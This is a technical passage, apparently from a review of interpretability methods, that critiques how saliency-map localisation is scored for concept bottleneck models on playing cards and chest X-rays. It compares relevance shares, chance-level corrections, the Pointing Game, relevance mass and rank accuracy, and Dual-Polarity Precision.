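Furby and colleagues made their maps with LRP, using the combination of rules described earlier, and plotted each card's positive share against its negative share. Each point is an average over five models trained from different random starting points. Each card appears in 143 to 206 validation images, so if they scored every appearance, each point covers roughly 700 to 1,000 maps.

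For encoders trained on random cards and poker cards, most positive shares fell between 70% and 80%, and most negative shares fell between 10% and 30%. The worked example at the start of this section, with a positive share of 75% and a negative share of 20%, is typical.

The right card has 75% of the positive relevance, six times as much as either of the other two, which have 12.5% each on average. The encoders were given only a list of the cards in each image, not their locations, and they learned to find the evidence for a card mostly on that card. This is good evidence that concept bottleneck models can do so, which the bird maps might have led one to doubt.

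The negative result is weaker. A negative share of 20% leaves 40% for each of the other two cards, twice as much as on the right one. But at 30%, the upper end of the range, the others have 35% each, which is close to an even split. A share that high shows only that the right card receives no more than an even portion of the evidence against it.

About a quarter of the positive relevance fell on the wrong cards, and the averages do not show why. Calculating the shares separately for images in which another card matches the concept's suit or rank would help distinguish a response to shared symbols from noise.

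The evidence on correlation between cards is less settled. In the first version of the paper, Furby and colleagues described random cards and poker cards as separate clusters, with higher positive and lower negative shares for random cards. They took this as a sign that reducing the correlation between concepts helps an encoder learn the right features. In the revised version, the two variants form a single cluster. The revised text doesn't explain this change, and the models' reported accuracies are the same in both versions.

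A single cluster would be unsurprising. Even in poker cards, the Jack of Spades appears without the Queen about 83% of the time, so an encoder that used the Queen as a substitute for the Jack would make many mistakes. The argument that correlated concepts lower the shares has to rest mainly on the class-level variant, in which some cards always appear together.

### A network without concept supervision

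For comparison, Furby and colleagues trained a network of the same design on poker cards with the concept error switched off, so it learned only from the poker hands. Its positive and negative shares both clustered around 30% to 40%, close to the 33% that an even spread would give.

This comparison is not an entirely fair test of whether concept supervision directs a network to the right card. The network without concept supervision has a layer of 52 units because it copies the design of the bottleneck models, but nothing in its training connects any unit to any card. The researchers took the units' names from the other models. For an image with the Jack of Spades, the Three of Spades and the Six of Diamonds, the first version of the paper reports values of 0.46, 0.75 and 0.97 for this network's corresponding units, while the encoder trained on random cards gave values above 0.99 for all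 three.

The unsupervised network's concept accuracy was 50.25%, about the same as tossing a coin for each card and far below the 94% from always answering "absent". So the unit labelled "Four of Clubs" has no meaningful connection with the Four of Clubs, and there is little reason to expect its relevance to fall on that card.

A share of about 33% is then almost guaranteed. Suppose this unit responded to whichever card was in the middle of the row and put all its relevance there. The Four of Clubs would be in the middle in about a third of the images that contain it, so its share would be 100% in those images and 0% in the rest, averaging about 33%. An average near a third therefore doesn't show that the network spread its relevance evenly. The evidence for that comes from the individual maps, in which Furby found relevance distributed over all three cards.

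The unsupervised network is more useful as a check on the measurement. Its shares are near a third when a unit is unrelated to the card it is named after, so the regions and the averaging don't produce high scores by themselves. But these results can't show that saliency in ordinary networks falls on the wrong parts of the input, because a unit that represented the Ten of Hearts perfectly would still score badly under the name "Four of Clubs".

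The network was also much worse at identifying poker hands, getting 67% right compared with 96% or more for the bottleneck models. Furby attributes this to the narrow layer, which restricts the network without any concept labels to help it use the layer well. But a narrow layer doesn't always do this much harm. Koh and colleagues trained a similar control on birds, and its error was 17.5%, compared with 17.3% for a network without the narrow layer. Perhaps 7,000 images are too few to learn what makes a pair or a flush without labels for the individual cards. Whatever the cause, the network had not properly learned to classify hands, and one that had might produce different maps.

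The bird experiments also suggest a fairer comparison. Koh and colleagues measured what their standard network had learned about concepts by training linear probes, rather than by treating its units as concepts. These probes are simple classifiers that predict each concept from a weighted sum of the network's neurons. They had a concept error of 9.3%, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models, so the network contained much information about the concepts without having a unit for each. The same method could be used with the playing cards, drawing the relevance maps from the probe's output for "Four of Clubs". That output would at least represent the right card, and its shares could be high or low depending on which parts of the image the network used.

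### Joint models

The unsupervised network trained only on the poker hands, which weren't used to train the encoders in the main comparison. The joint models, which train on the cards and the hands together, are a closer match to the unsupervised network. Furby and colleagues trained them on the same poker-card images, with a weight of 0.98 on the concept error, compared with 0 for the unsupervised network. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also differed, so the match isn't perfect.

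In Furby's thesis, the joint models again placed a high share of their positive relevance on the right card, so the high shares of the other encoders probably did not depend on keeping the hands out of their training. The problem with the unsupervised units remains, because their names are still arbitrary. There are no joint results for random cards, because joint training requires a single dataset for the encoder and the hand predictor. The hands in that variant are so uneven that Furby trained the encoder on random cards and the hand predictor on poker cards.

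The joint models were slightly less accurate than the independently trained ones, at 99.87% against 99.96% for the cards and 96.0% against 99.4% for the hands. A saliency map can be well placed even when the prediction is wrong. In the example image with the Jack of Spades, a joint model gave the jack a value of 0.459, just below the threshold for "present", but Furby and colleagues report that the positive relevance was on the expected card.

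## Choosing the region, the denominator and the chance level

The playing-card shares ignore relevance on the background. Suppose the map for a card has 30 units of positive relevance on that card, 10 on the other two cards and 60 on the background texture. The positive share is 75% (30/40) if the denominator includes only the cards, but 30% (30/100) if it includes the whole image.

The denominator determines which faults the share can detect. If the background had 6,000 units instead of 60, the share among the cards would still be 75%, while the share of the whole image would fall to 0.5%. An encoder that took nearly all its evidence from the background could score very well if the denominator includes only the cards. This risk is small for the playing cards because Furby and colleagues chose the backgrounds at random, so the backgrounds carry no information about the cards. The risk is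 much greater for chest X-rays, where an encoder might rely on a text marker in the corner that no radiologist would outline.

Counting only the concept regions causes two further problems with X-rays. If an image has only one outlined finding, any relevance on it gives a share of 100%, however much lies elsewhere. Outlines can also overlap, so adding up the regions would count the shared pixels twice. For example, "lung opacity", a general term for a patch of lung that looks too white, can cover the same pixels as "consolidation", which means lung filled with fluid or other material.

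The whole image is a stricter denominator, but it also includes more noise. If the background is ten times as large as the card and its pixels have, on average, a tenth as much positive relevance as the card's, the background and the card receive the same total. The card's share then can't exceed 50%, even though the card stands out clearly on the map.

### The share that an even spread would give

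Large regions collect more relevance than small ones because of their size. If positive relevance is spread evenly over the counted area, a region that covers a fraction m of that area receives a share m of the relevance. This is the chance level, and it is the same for negative relevance. When the region is one of three equal cards, the chance level is a third. When the region is an outline on an X-ray and the denominator is the whole image, the chance level is the outline's area divided by the image's.

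A positive share of 30% is therefore poor for a region that covers 40% of the image and very good for one that covers 2%. There are two simple ways to correct a share S for the size of the region:

ratio to chance = S / m

rescaled share = (S − m) / (1 − m)

The ratio is the average relevance per pixel inside the region divided by the average over the whole counted area. It is 1 at the chance level and has a maximum of 1/m. The rescaled share is 0 at the chance level and 1 when all the relevance falls inside the region. It measures the fraction q of the relevance that goes specifically to the region, assuming the rest spreads evenly over the counted area. The region then receives q plus its portion of the rest, so S = q + (1 − q)m, and solving for q gives the rescaled share.

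| Region | m | S | S / m | (S − m) / (1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One card out of three | 33% | 75% | 2.25 | 0.63 |
| Half of the image | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| A hundredth of the image | 1% | 5% | 5 | 0.04 |

The two corrections rank the half-image region and the tiny one differently. A region that covers half the image can't have a ratio above 2, so 1.2 looks worse than it is. The tiny region has a ratio of 5 even though 95% of the relevance falls outside it. Averaging ratios over many images also gives the smallest regions a lot of influence, and in those regions a few stray pixels can produce a ratio of 20. It is probably best to report S and m along with whichever correction suits the question.

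The same formulas work for the negative share, where a good result is below the chance level. A negative share of 20% on one card out of three has a ratio of 0.6 and a rescaled share of −0.2.

Corrections for area are about as old as LRP. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) divides the average relevance per pixel outside an object's box by the average inside it, so a high value means that the classifier relies heavily on context. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) scores only photographs in which the box covers less than 33% of the image. It also rejects the relevance share because a few pixels with extreme values could dominate the sum, which made plain gradients look like the best method on one network. Instead, for a box of n pixels, it measures the fraction of the n most relevant pixels that fall inside. Extreme values then have no extra weight, but the chance level is still m.

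### Chance levels that allow for position

An even spread over the whole image is an easy standard to beat on X-rays, because a network can learn to ignore the borders without learning anything about a particular finding. Suppose the chest fills half the image and a finding inside it fills a tenth of the image. A map that covers only the chest, evenly, gives the finding 20% of its relevance, which is twice the chance level of 10%.

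Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured this general preference for the chest. They calculated S/m for a region containing the lungs and heart, using two networks trained at one American hospital and tested there and at two external sites. For findings that DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, classified as present, the median ratio with Grad-CAM was between 1.55 and 1.67. For a vision transformer it was between 0.98 and 1.21, close to the value of 1 that an even spread would give.

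The ratio was little help in spotting mistakes. At the training hospital, a correct report from DenseNet-121 had a higher ratio than a wrong one 48% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the Vietnamese images, it did 62% of the time. This is not too surprising, since a region that includes the entire chest can't show whether the network used the right part of it.

A stricter test accounts for where a finding usually appears. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned saliency maps into boxes, moved each box to another position and scored it again. On one set of X-rays, the maps from Grad-CAM and a related method beat the moved boxes for only two of eight findings. Three radiologists beat them for four to seven, so the test is hard but possible to pass. On another set, a box in a fixed position got a perfect score for an enlarged heart, because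 the heart is always in roughly the same place. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) includes a similar control, which is given the findings in an image and puts each at its usual location.

The idea also applies to relevance shares. One could compute the share using each patient's outline and the map of another patient with the same finding. If the share barely drops, the maps reflect where the finding usually is rather than where it is in the individual patient.

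### How exact the region has to be

The outlines for the chest X-ray shares come from CheXlocalize, the collection described in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021). Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined ten kinds of finding in 902 images from CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital.

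Three other radiologists outlined the same findings in the test images, and their outlines often differed from the originals. Saporta and colleagues measured agreement by intersection over union, the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. The highest average was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. If two outlines of equal size overlap that much, about a sixth of each lies outside the other. A difference of a few points between two encoders' shares could therefore depend on who drew the outlines.

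Boxes take less work to draw than outlines but include more background. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives the example of an aeroplane photographed during take-off, whose slim, tilted shape leaves much of its box empty. Suppose an object covers 2% of an image and receives 20% of the relevance, while its box covers 10% and receives 30%. Replacing the outline with the box lowers the ratio to chance from 10 to 3 but raises the rescaled share from 0.18 to 0.22. Scores based on boxes are therefore not comparable with scores based on outlines, even after correcting for area.

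Masks can also come from segmentation models, which saves drawing them by hand but adds another source of error. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* combines the lung masks from two such models by keeping every pixel that either one marked, then cleans up the boundaries and has a doctor inspect the results. Combining the masks this way makes it less likely that part of a lung is cut off, but it enlarges the region and so raises its chance level.

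Relevance just outside an outline is hard to classify. The heart's size is visible from its border with the lung, and a network needs pixels on both sides to detect that border. Coarse saliency maps blur the border further. One remedy is to enlarge the region by a fixed margin, as Chapagai and colleagues did with their chest region. But adding 10 pixels on each side increases the area of a square 100 pixels wide by 44% and quadruples the area of one 20 pixels wide. The chance level must be calculated from the enlarged area, and the region for a small finding may be mostly margin.

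Some concepts have no suitable region. Saporta and colleagues left out pneumonia because it is a clinical diagnosis that can't be made from the X-ray alone. They also left out fractures, because fewer than ten test images showed one, so we can't use their outlines to check whether a model that reports a fracture has used the bone or the splint. Even when a finding is outlined, some of the evidence for it may lie outside the outline. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so an encoder that did the same would need pixels outside the heart.

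### Saliency maps compared with radiologists

Saporta and colleagues drew up the outlines to find out whether saliency maps locate findings as well as radiologists do. They tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP, and used the three additional radiologists as the human benchmark. They measured how much each map's most relevant area overlapped the reference outline, and how often the single most relevant pixel fell inside the outline (the hit rate).

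Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% worse. It beat them on overlap for consolidation and for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The overlap gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%. Maps were worse for findings that were small or had complex shapes. The preprint also listed findings that appear in several places, but the abstract of the journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), mentions only size and shape.

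A network can detect an object accurately even when its saliency map locates the object poorly. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the most relevant pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have used something that accompanies devices, or Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to follow a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM's maps are only 14 cells wide before they are enlarged to the size of the X-ray, often about 2,000 pixels, so each cell ends up about 140 pixels wide.

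They concluded that a poor score can't show whether the network or the saliency method is at fault. A faulty method can give a network that uses the right pixels as bad a score as a faithful method gives one that uses the wrong pixels. Relevance shares have the same ambiguity because they also measure an encoder and a saliency method together.

Other researchers have since reused the outlines. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses them to test how well multimodal language models can locate findings. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with radiologists in 2026 and got a similar result. The most relevant pixel fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

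### The positive shares on chest X-rays

Furby and colleagues used CheXpert to test whether their playing-card result held for real images with instance-level labels. The dataset records 14 observations for each X-ray. They used 13 as concepts and the last, "no finding", as the label. A program had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, so some are wrong. Furby and colleagues counted every uncertain finding as present. Their encoder was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ordinary photographs. They trained it on images 512 pixels wide, with five runs each for sequential and joint training.

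The average concept accuracy was 75.8% for the sequential models and 74.7% for the joint ones, which may be no better than always answering "absent". Chapagai and colleagues list how often eight of the 13 concepts occur in frontal images from CheXpert's validation and test sets, and for those eight, always answering "absent" would be right about 85% of the time. The figure for all 13 is probably lower, because some of the other five, such as support devices, are more common. A network can also rank patients correctly but score a low accuracy because its threshold is badly placed. Even so, these encoders were far less reliable than the ones for playing cards, and there is less reason to expect well-placed relevance from an encoder that often gets the concept wrong.

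They chose Guided Grad-CAM for the saliency maps because Saporta and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM did well on this dataset. That comparison covered seven methods but not Guided Grad-CAM, so it supports the choice only indirectly.

In the example maps, the relevance for atelectasis and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) fell mostly inside the outlines. The relevance for an enlarged heart covered part of its outline, and the relevance for support devices missed the outline. But the encoder gave "support devices" a value of only 0.21, so it had not detected the device. If the average shares include cases like this one, they combine failures to detect a finding with failures to use the right pixels. Saporta and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by scoring only findings that the network had detected.

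Furby and colleagues calculated the shares with the whole image as the denominator. The highest average positive share for any concept was just under 40%. The instance-level encoders produced clearly distinct maps for different concepts, and for most concepts their shares were higher than those of encoders trained on class-level labels. But Furby and colleagues acknowledge that the instance-level encoders did not consistently use semantically meaningful features.

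Furby later described the alignment on X-rays as slightly lower than on playing cards and attributed the difference to inaccurate labels. Inaccurate labels are a plausible cause, but we can't tell from the shares how large the difference is, because the two experiments used different denominators. In the example at the start of this section, changing the denominator alone reduces a share from 75% to 30%.

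Whether 40% is a good result depends on the size of the outlines. In the dataset where Qiu measured them, the annotated boxes typically covered about 8% of the image. For a region of that size, a share of 40% would be five times the chance level, with a rescaled share of about 0.35. For a finding that covers 30% of the image, it would be only 1.3 times the chance level, with a rescaled share of 0.14. The positive shares would be much more informative with the area of each concept's outlines beside them.

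The coarseness of the maps may also limit the share. Qiu found that the boxes from Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 were typically 2.8 times as large as the radiologists' boxes. If a map spreads its relevance evenly over an area 2.8 times as large as the finding, the finding receives 1/2.8, or 36%, of the relevance even when the map is centred on it. This comparison is rough, because relevance is usually stronger near the centre of the map, and the larger images Furby and colleagues used should give a finer grid. Even so, a share below 40% doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder is using the wrong part of the chest.

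### Why the negative shares were almost the same

The negative shares were so close to the positive ones that Furby and colleagues left them out of their plot. When the two shares are equal, the sign of the relevance gives no information about its location. Suppose a map has 60 units of positive relevance and 40 of negative, and 35% of each falls inside the outline. The outline then contains 21 positive units and 14 negative ones, with 39 and 26 outside. The ratio is 3 to 2 in both places, so red makes up the same proportion of the relevance in the finding as in the rest of the image.

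*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defines a related score, the "positive percentage" of a box, as the box's positive relevance divided by its total absolute relevance. In the example, this is 60% both inside the outline and for the whole map. The two percentages always match when the positive and negative shares are equal.

The positive and negative shares can be equal and still be well above the chance level. If the outline in the example covers 5% of the image, each share is seven times the chance level. The map then shows that the area mattered, but not that it counted towards the concept.

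Guided Grad-CAM could produce nearly equal shares by itself, because it tends to give opposite signs to the two sides of an edge. Suppose a map has 100 edges, each with one unit of positive relevance on one side and one unit of negative relevance on the other. If 35 of the edges lie inside the outline, both shares are 35%. If some edges are stronger than others, both shares change equally. They differ only where the outline runs between the two sides of an edge. Furby gives much the same explanation, that this method puts positive and negative values close together.

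The negative share therefore can't serve its purpose on these maps, because Guided Grad-CAM would put it near the positive share even for an encoder that had learned the concept perfectly. Applying Guided Grad-CAM to the playing-card encoders could test this explanation. If their shares also became nearly equal, the saliency method would be responsible, because the same encoders and images gave typical shares of about 75% and 20% with LRP.

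## Other localisation scores and how they treat sign

Most other localisation scores ignore negative relevance or count it as positive. On the chest X-rays, the negative share added almost nothing to the positive share.

We can compare the scores on a four-pixel map. Two pixels are in the concept region, with relevances of +6 and −1, and two are outside it, with +2 and −4. Dividing by the positive and negative totals for the whole image gives a positive share of 6/8, or 75%, and a negative share of 1/5, or 20%.

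### The Pointing Game and the Distance Pointing Game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the Pointing Game to test whether a saliency map can pick out one kind of object in a crowded photograph. For a photograph that contains an elephant, they drew the map for "elephant" and found its most relevant pixel. If that pixel lay on an elephant, it was a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for each kind of object is

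accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

and the overall score is the average over all kinds. They also accepted pixels up to 15 pixels outside the annotated region, because one of the methods produced maps only seven cells across.

The four-pixel map is a hit because its highest value, +6, is inside the region. It would still be a hit if the image had a thousand pixels with +5 outside the region, since only the highest pixel counts.

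The game is also easy to win when the object is large and central. On VOC07, a standard set of test photographs, pointing at the centre of every image scored 69.5%. LRP scored 68.1% with one of the networks, slightly worse than this method, which ignores the image's content. On COCO, whose images often show several kinds of object, pointing at the centre scored only 27.7%, and LRP scored 32.5% with the same network.

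Whether the sign matters depends on the definition of "most relevant". If it means the highest value, a negative pixel can be chosen only when the map has no positive ones. But for plain gradients and deconvolution, Zhang and colleagues used the largest absolute value across the colour channels. If the −4 in the four-pixel map were −8, this version would choose that pixel, the strongest evidence against the concept, and record a miss.

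They encountered the loss of sign when they tried to sharpen the maps by subtraction, as contrastive LRP later did. Subtracting the gradient map for "not an elephant" from the one for "elephant" left a blank map, because the gradients for the two outputs differ only in sign and so have identical absolute values.

Subtraction worked much better with their own method, Excitation Backprop, which divides relevance in the same way as LRP's α = 1, β = 0 rule. With the network GoogLeNet, it raised the score on VOC07 from 79.3% to 85.1%. On a harder subset, in which the target is small and other kinds of object are present, the score rose from 60.4% to 72.3%. Evidence against the object therefore helped to locate it, even though the finished maps had no negative values. (Zhang and colleagues set those to zero after subtracting.)

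The same subtraction made the maps worse at another task, drawing a box around the main object in a photograph. The error rate rose from 38.7% to 57.0% because the contrastive maps usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of the object. Highlighting an elephant's trunk is enough for the Pointing Game, which checks a single pixel, but a box around the trunk misses most of the elephant.

The distance that Furby and colleagues measured on the CUB bird photographs in 2023 comes from an adaptation of this game, the Distance Pointing Game. If (x, y) is the map's strongest pixel and (x\*, y\*) is the marked point for the body part, then

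average miss = mean of √((x − x\*)² + (y − y\*)²)

LRP missed by about 100 pixels on average in images 299 pixels wide, which is hard to judge without a chance level. Two pixels picked at random from a square of that width are 156 pixels apart on average. Always pointing at the centre would miss by an average of 114 pixels if bird parts were scattered evenly over the photographs, and probably by less in practice, because photographers tend to put the bird near the middle. LRP's maps may therefore have been no better at finding the right body part than a fixed point in the middle of the picture.

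Plain gradients did about as well as LRP and better than integrated gradients. Furby and colleagues suspected that noisy maps might be distorting the averages, so they also compared the shortest tenth of the distances and got much the same result.

If a score measures the distance from the strongest pixel to a marked point, equally good maps score worse on large parts than on small ones. The strongest pixel could be on the wing and still be far from the wing's marked point. A score that uses a region avoids this problem.

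### Adding up the relevance

Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* defines it as

relevance mass accuracy = sum of relevance inside the region / sum of relevance over the whole image

The formula works only for maps without negative values. On the four-pixel map, dividing the signed sums would give 5/3, the same impossible share as in the playing-card example.

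The relevance values therefore have to be made non-negative first. The CLEVR-XAI paper lists ten ways of pooling the values of a pixel's three colour channels into one non-negative number. Suppose a pixel has a relevance of +1 in red, −3 in green and +1 in blue, which adds up to −1. Keeping only the positive part of the sum gives 0. Setting the negative channel to zero before adding gives 2, adding the absolute values gives 5, and adding the squares gives 11. The last three methods give a positive value to a pixel that lowered the output, so it raises the localisation score if it lies inside the region.

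For each saliency method, the paper reports the pooling that scored highest, so the comparison can treat negative relevance differently from one method to another.

On the four-pixel map, keeping the positive values gives 6/8, or 75%. Taking absolute values gives 7/13, or 54%, and squaring gives 37/57, or 65%. The absolute version is a weighted average of the two shares:

absolute share = w × positive share + (1 − w) × negative share

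Here w is the fraction of the total absolute relevance that is positive, which is 8/13 for this map. Furby and colleagues read a high positive share and a low negative share as signs of a good map. Averaging the two shares contradicts this, because it rewards negative relevance inside the region and penalises it outside. The average also depends on the amount of negative relevance. If every negative value were ten times larger, the absolute share would fall from 54% to 28%, while the positive and negative shares would stay the same.

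*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses relevance mass accuracy outside image recognition, to check models that classify disturbances in electrical power. The region is the part of the signal that contains the disturbance, and signed maps again have to be made non-negative before scoring.

The Energy Pointing Game replaces the single strongest pixel of the Pointing Game with all the relevance, or "energy", in the map. In the version that Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use for concepts, it is

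energy score = sum of R⁺ inside the region / sum of R⁺ over the whole image

This score is the positive share with the whole image as the denominator, or relevance mass accuracy with only the positive values kept. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) uses the same ratio under the name "attribution localization", and *READ* (2026) calls it "energy pointing" and applies it to boxes in video. Results under these names are directly comparable in principle if the regions and saliency methods match.

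Like any positive share on its own, the energy score can't show whether the region contains evidence against the concept. Changing the −1 in the four-pixel map to −100 would leave the score at 75%.

An earlier version, in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), removes the signs by shifting the values instead. It applies min-max normalisation, which subtracts the map's lowest value from every pixel and divides by the range, so that all values run from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the score when the map's lowest value is zero, as is usual with Grad-CAM, because the score is a ratio and every pixel is divided by the same number.

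Min-max scaling would cause serious errors on a signed map. The four relevances, +6, −1, +2 and −4, would become 1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0. The share inside the region would be 1.3/1.9, or 68%, and the −1 pixel would raise that share. Pixels with no relevance would cause a larger error, because each would become 0.4. If the image also had 96 such pixels outside the region, the energy score would drop to 3%, whereas the positive share would still be 75%.

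### Relevance rank accuracy

Relevance rank accuracy, from the same CLEVR-XAI paper, uses the order of the pixels instead of their values. If the region has K pixels, one takes the K most relevant pixels in the image and counts how many lie inside:

relevance rank accuracy = number of the top K pixels inside the region / K

This is the calculation that *Restricting the Flow* applied to boxes, with the same resistance to extreme values and the same chance level.

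The region in the four-pixel map has two pixels, so K is 2. The two highest values are +6 and +2, and only the +6 is inside the region. The rank accuracy is therefore 50%, the chance level for a region that covers half the image, even though the region has three times as much positive relevance as the rest.

Rank accuracy can also be too strict when a model uses only part of the region. Suppose a card covers 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image. If the 20 pixels that show its symbols have positive relevance and all other pixels have zero, the positive share is 100%. But the top 100 pixels must include 80 zeros, and if the software picks those at random, only about six or seven will be on the card. The rank accuracy is then about 27%. The CLEVR-XAI paper presents both of its scores as not requiring relevance to fill the region, but this is true only of the mass score, because rank accuracy is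 perfect only if every pixel in the region outranks every pixel outside it.

Some papers also report the intersection over union between the top K pixels and the region. Both contain K pixels, so this score adds no information beyond the rank accuracy. If the rank accuracy is r, the overlap is rK pixels and the union is (2 − r)K pixels, so the intersection over union is r/(2 − r). For example, a rank accuracy of 50% gives an intersection over union of 33%.

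Ranking pixels by signed value puts negative pixels last, below pixels that had no effect. Ranking them by absolute value moves the pixels with the strongest evidence against the concept towards the top, and the score then counts them as support.

### Dual-Polarity Precision

Cedro and Chlebus proposed Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP) in 2026 because the usual scores discard the sign. They split the map into R⁺ and R⁻, as Furby and colleagues did, and calculate two precisions over the whole image:

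P_pos = positive relevance inside the region / all positive relevance

P_neg = negative relevance outside the region / all negative relevance

DPP = (P_pos + P_neg) / 2

(Each denominator also includes a tiny number to avoid division by zero.) For the four-pixel map, P_pos is 6/8 and P_neg is 4/5, so DPP is (0.75 + 0.80)/2 = 0.775.

P_pos is the positive share. P_neg is 1 minus the negative share, because any negative relevance that isn't inside the region is outside it. Therefore

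DPP = (positive share + 1 − negative share) / 2

which is the same as 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares.

If relevance is spread evenly, both shares equal the fraction m of the image that the region covers. The two m's cancel, so the DPP is 0.5 for a region of any size, and one can recognise a chance result without measuring the outlines.

Any map with equal positive and negative shares has a DPP of 0.5, even if its relevance isn't spread evenly. The X-ray outline that received 35% of both the positive and the negative relevance would have a DPP of 0.5, even though it covered only 5% of the image. An encoder that recognises a playing card from that card alone would also score 0.5 if both of its shares were 100%, the same as a map of random noise.

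The average can also hide which of the two shares is poor. A DPP of 0.775 could come from shares of 75% and 20%, as in the four-pixel map, from 95% and 40%, or from 55% and 0%. In the last case, nearly half of the positive relevance lies outside the region. Someone who wants to know whether the model used the right pixels would judge these three maps quite differently.

The table gives the scores for the four-pixel map, and for the same map with its negative values multiplied by ten.

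| Score | Original map | Negative values × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game, highest value | hit | hit |
| Pointing Game, largest absolute value | hit | miss |
| Energy Pointing Game (positive share) | 75% | 75% |
| Negative share | 20% | 20% |
| Relevance mass accuracy, absolute values | 54% | 28% |
| Relevance mass accuracy, squares | 65% | 8% |
| Relevance rank accuracy, signed values | 50% | 50% |
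| DPP | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Ratio of signed sums | 167% | 10% |

The ratio in the last row falls to 10% because both sums are now negative, −4 inside the region and −42 in total. A ratio of signed sums can therefore be wrong and still look plausible.

### DPP and rank accuracy in eleven models

Cedro and Chlebus used DPP and relevance rank accuracy to test whether larger image models have better-placed saliency. They trained or fine-tuned 11 ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer models with 7 million to 303 million parameters. Each model made a yes-or-no prediction on one of three datasets: chest X-rays with outlined COVID infections, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays with outlined pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They drew saliency maps with five methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation. GradientSHAP is similar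 to integrated gradients but averages over several noisy baselines. Feature permutation swaps square patches between images and measures how much the model's performance changes.

They scored 600 images for each combination, drawn from three training runs. Three model families, three datasets, five saliency methods and two scores make 90 comparisons between models of different sizes. The largest model in the family scored best in 11 of them. In another 31, the difference was statistically significant but a smaller model did at least as well, and the remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were small.

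This is reasonable evidence that bigger models don't reliably have better-placed saliency, but many of the comparisons were unlikely to show a difference. With the three gradient-based methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP), every model on every dataset had an average DPP between 0.495 and 0.504, so by the formula above, the average positive and negative shares never differed by more than about one percentage point.

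These scores account for 27 of the 90 comparisons, and for at least six of the 11 in which the largest model won. In those six, it led the next model by at most 0.004. For example, ResNet-101 beat ResNet-18 on the COVID images by 0.503 to 0.500 with integrated gradients. With 600 images per model, a difference this small can be statistically significant but have no practical meaning.

The maps with a DPP near 0.5 were probably not random, although Cedro and Chlebus describe that value as the level of random allocation. They acknowledge that the score "provides limited discriminative signal" for these methods. On the COVID images, plain gradients had rank accuracies of 0.247 to 0.296, while an even spread of relevance would give about 0.18. The strongest positive relevance therefore fell on the infections more often than it would by chance. Since the two shares were nearly equal, negative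 relevance was probably concentrated there too.

The explanation may be the same as for Guided Grad-CAM, since gradients also tend to have opposite signs on the two sides of an edge. Furby and colleagues' X-ray maps would also have a DPP of about 0.5, because their positive and negative shares were almost equal.

Another of Cedro and Chlebus's checks also suggests that DPP shows little about what a network has learned when it is used with these methods. They replaced the weights in ten layers of a trained network with random ones and redrew the maps. In their example image, the rank accuracy of the gradient-based maps fell, but DPP stayed close to 0.5.

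Feature permutation gave more varied results. Its highest DPP was 0.614, for DenseNet-169 on the COVID images, so the average positive share was about 23 percentage points higher than the negative one. Each of its values covers a patch 16 pixels wide, so opposite signs on the two sides of an edge can't cancel out in the same way. But on the pet photographs its DPP ranged from 0.453 to 0.509, so even this method rarely separated positive from negative relevance there.

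### The baseline for positive-only maps

Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so they need a different baseline. P_neg is zero divided by a tiny number, which is zero, so DPP is half the positive share. The highest possible score is 0.5, which a map reaches only if all its relevance is inside the region.

Cedro and Chlebus give the baseline for such maps as 0. But an even spread puts a fraction m of the relevance inside the region, so its DPP is m/2. A score of 0 would require a map that avoids the region completely. The average outlines cover 18.1% of the COVID images, 29.7% of the pet photographs and 1.4% of the pneumothorax images, which gives these baselines:

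| Dataset | DPP of an even spread | Grad-CAM, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| COVID | 0.09 | 0.097 to 0.149 |
| Pets | 0.15 | 0.155 to 0.225 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.007 | 0.007 to 0.010 |

On the pet photographs, saliency spread evenly over the picture would give a positive share of 30%. Grad-CAM's share was 45% for the best model, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs, but only 31% for the smaller vision transformer, which still identified the pets almost perfectly. Cedro and Chlebus's statement that Grad-CAM was clearly above the baseline therefore holds for the ResNet-50 but not for the smaller transformer.

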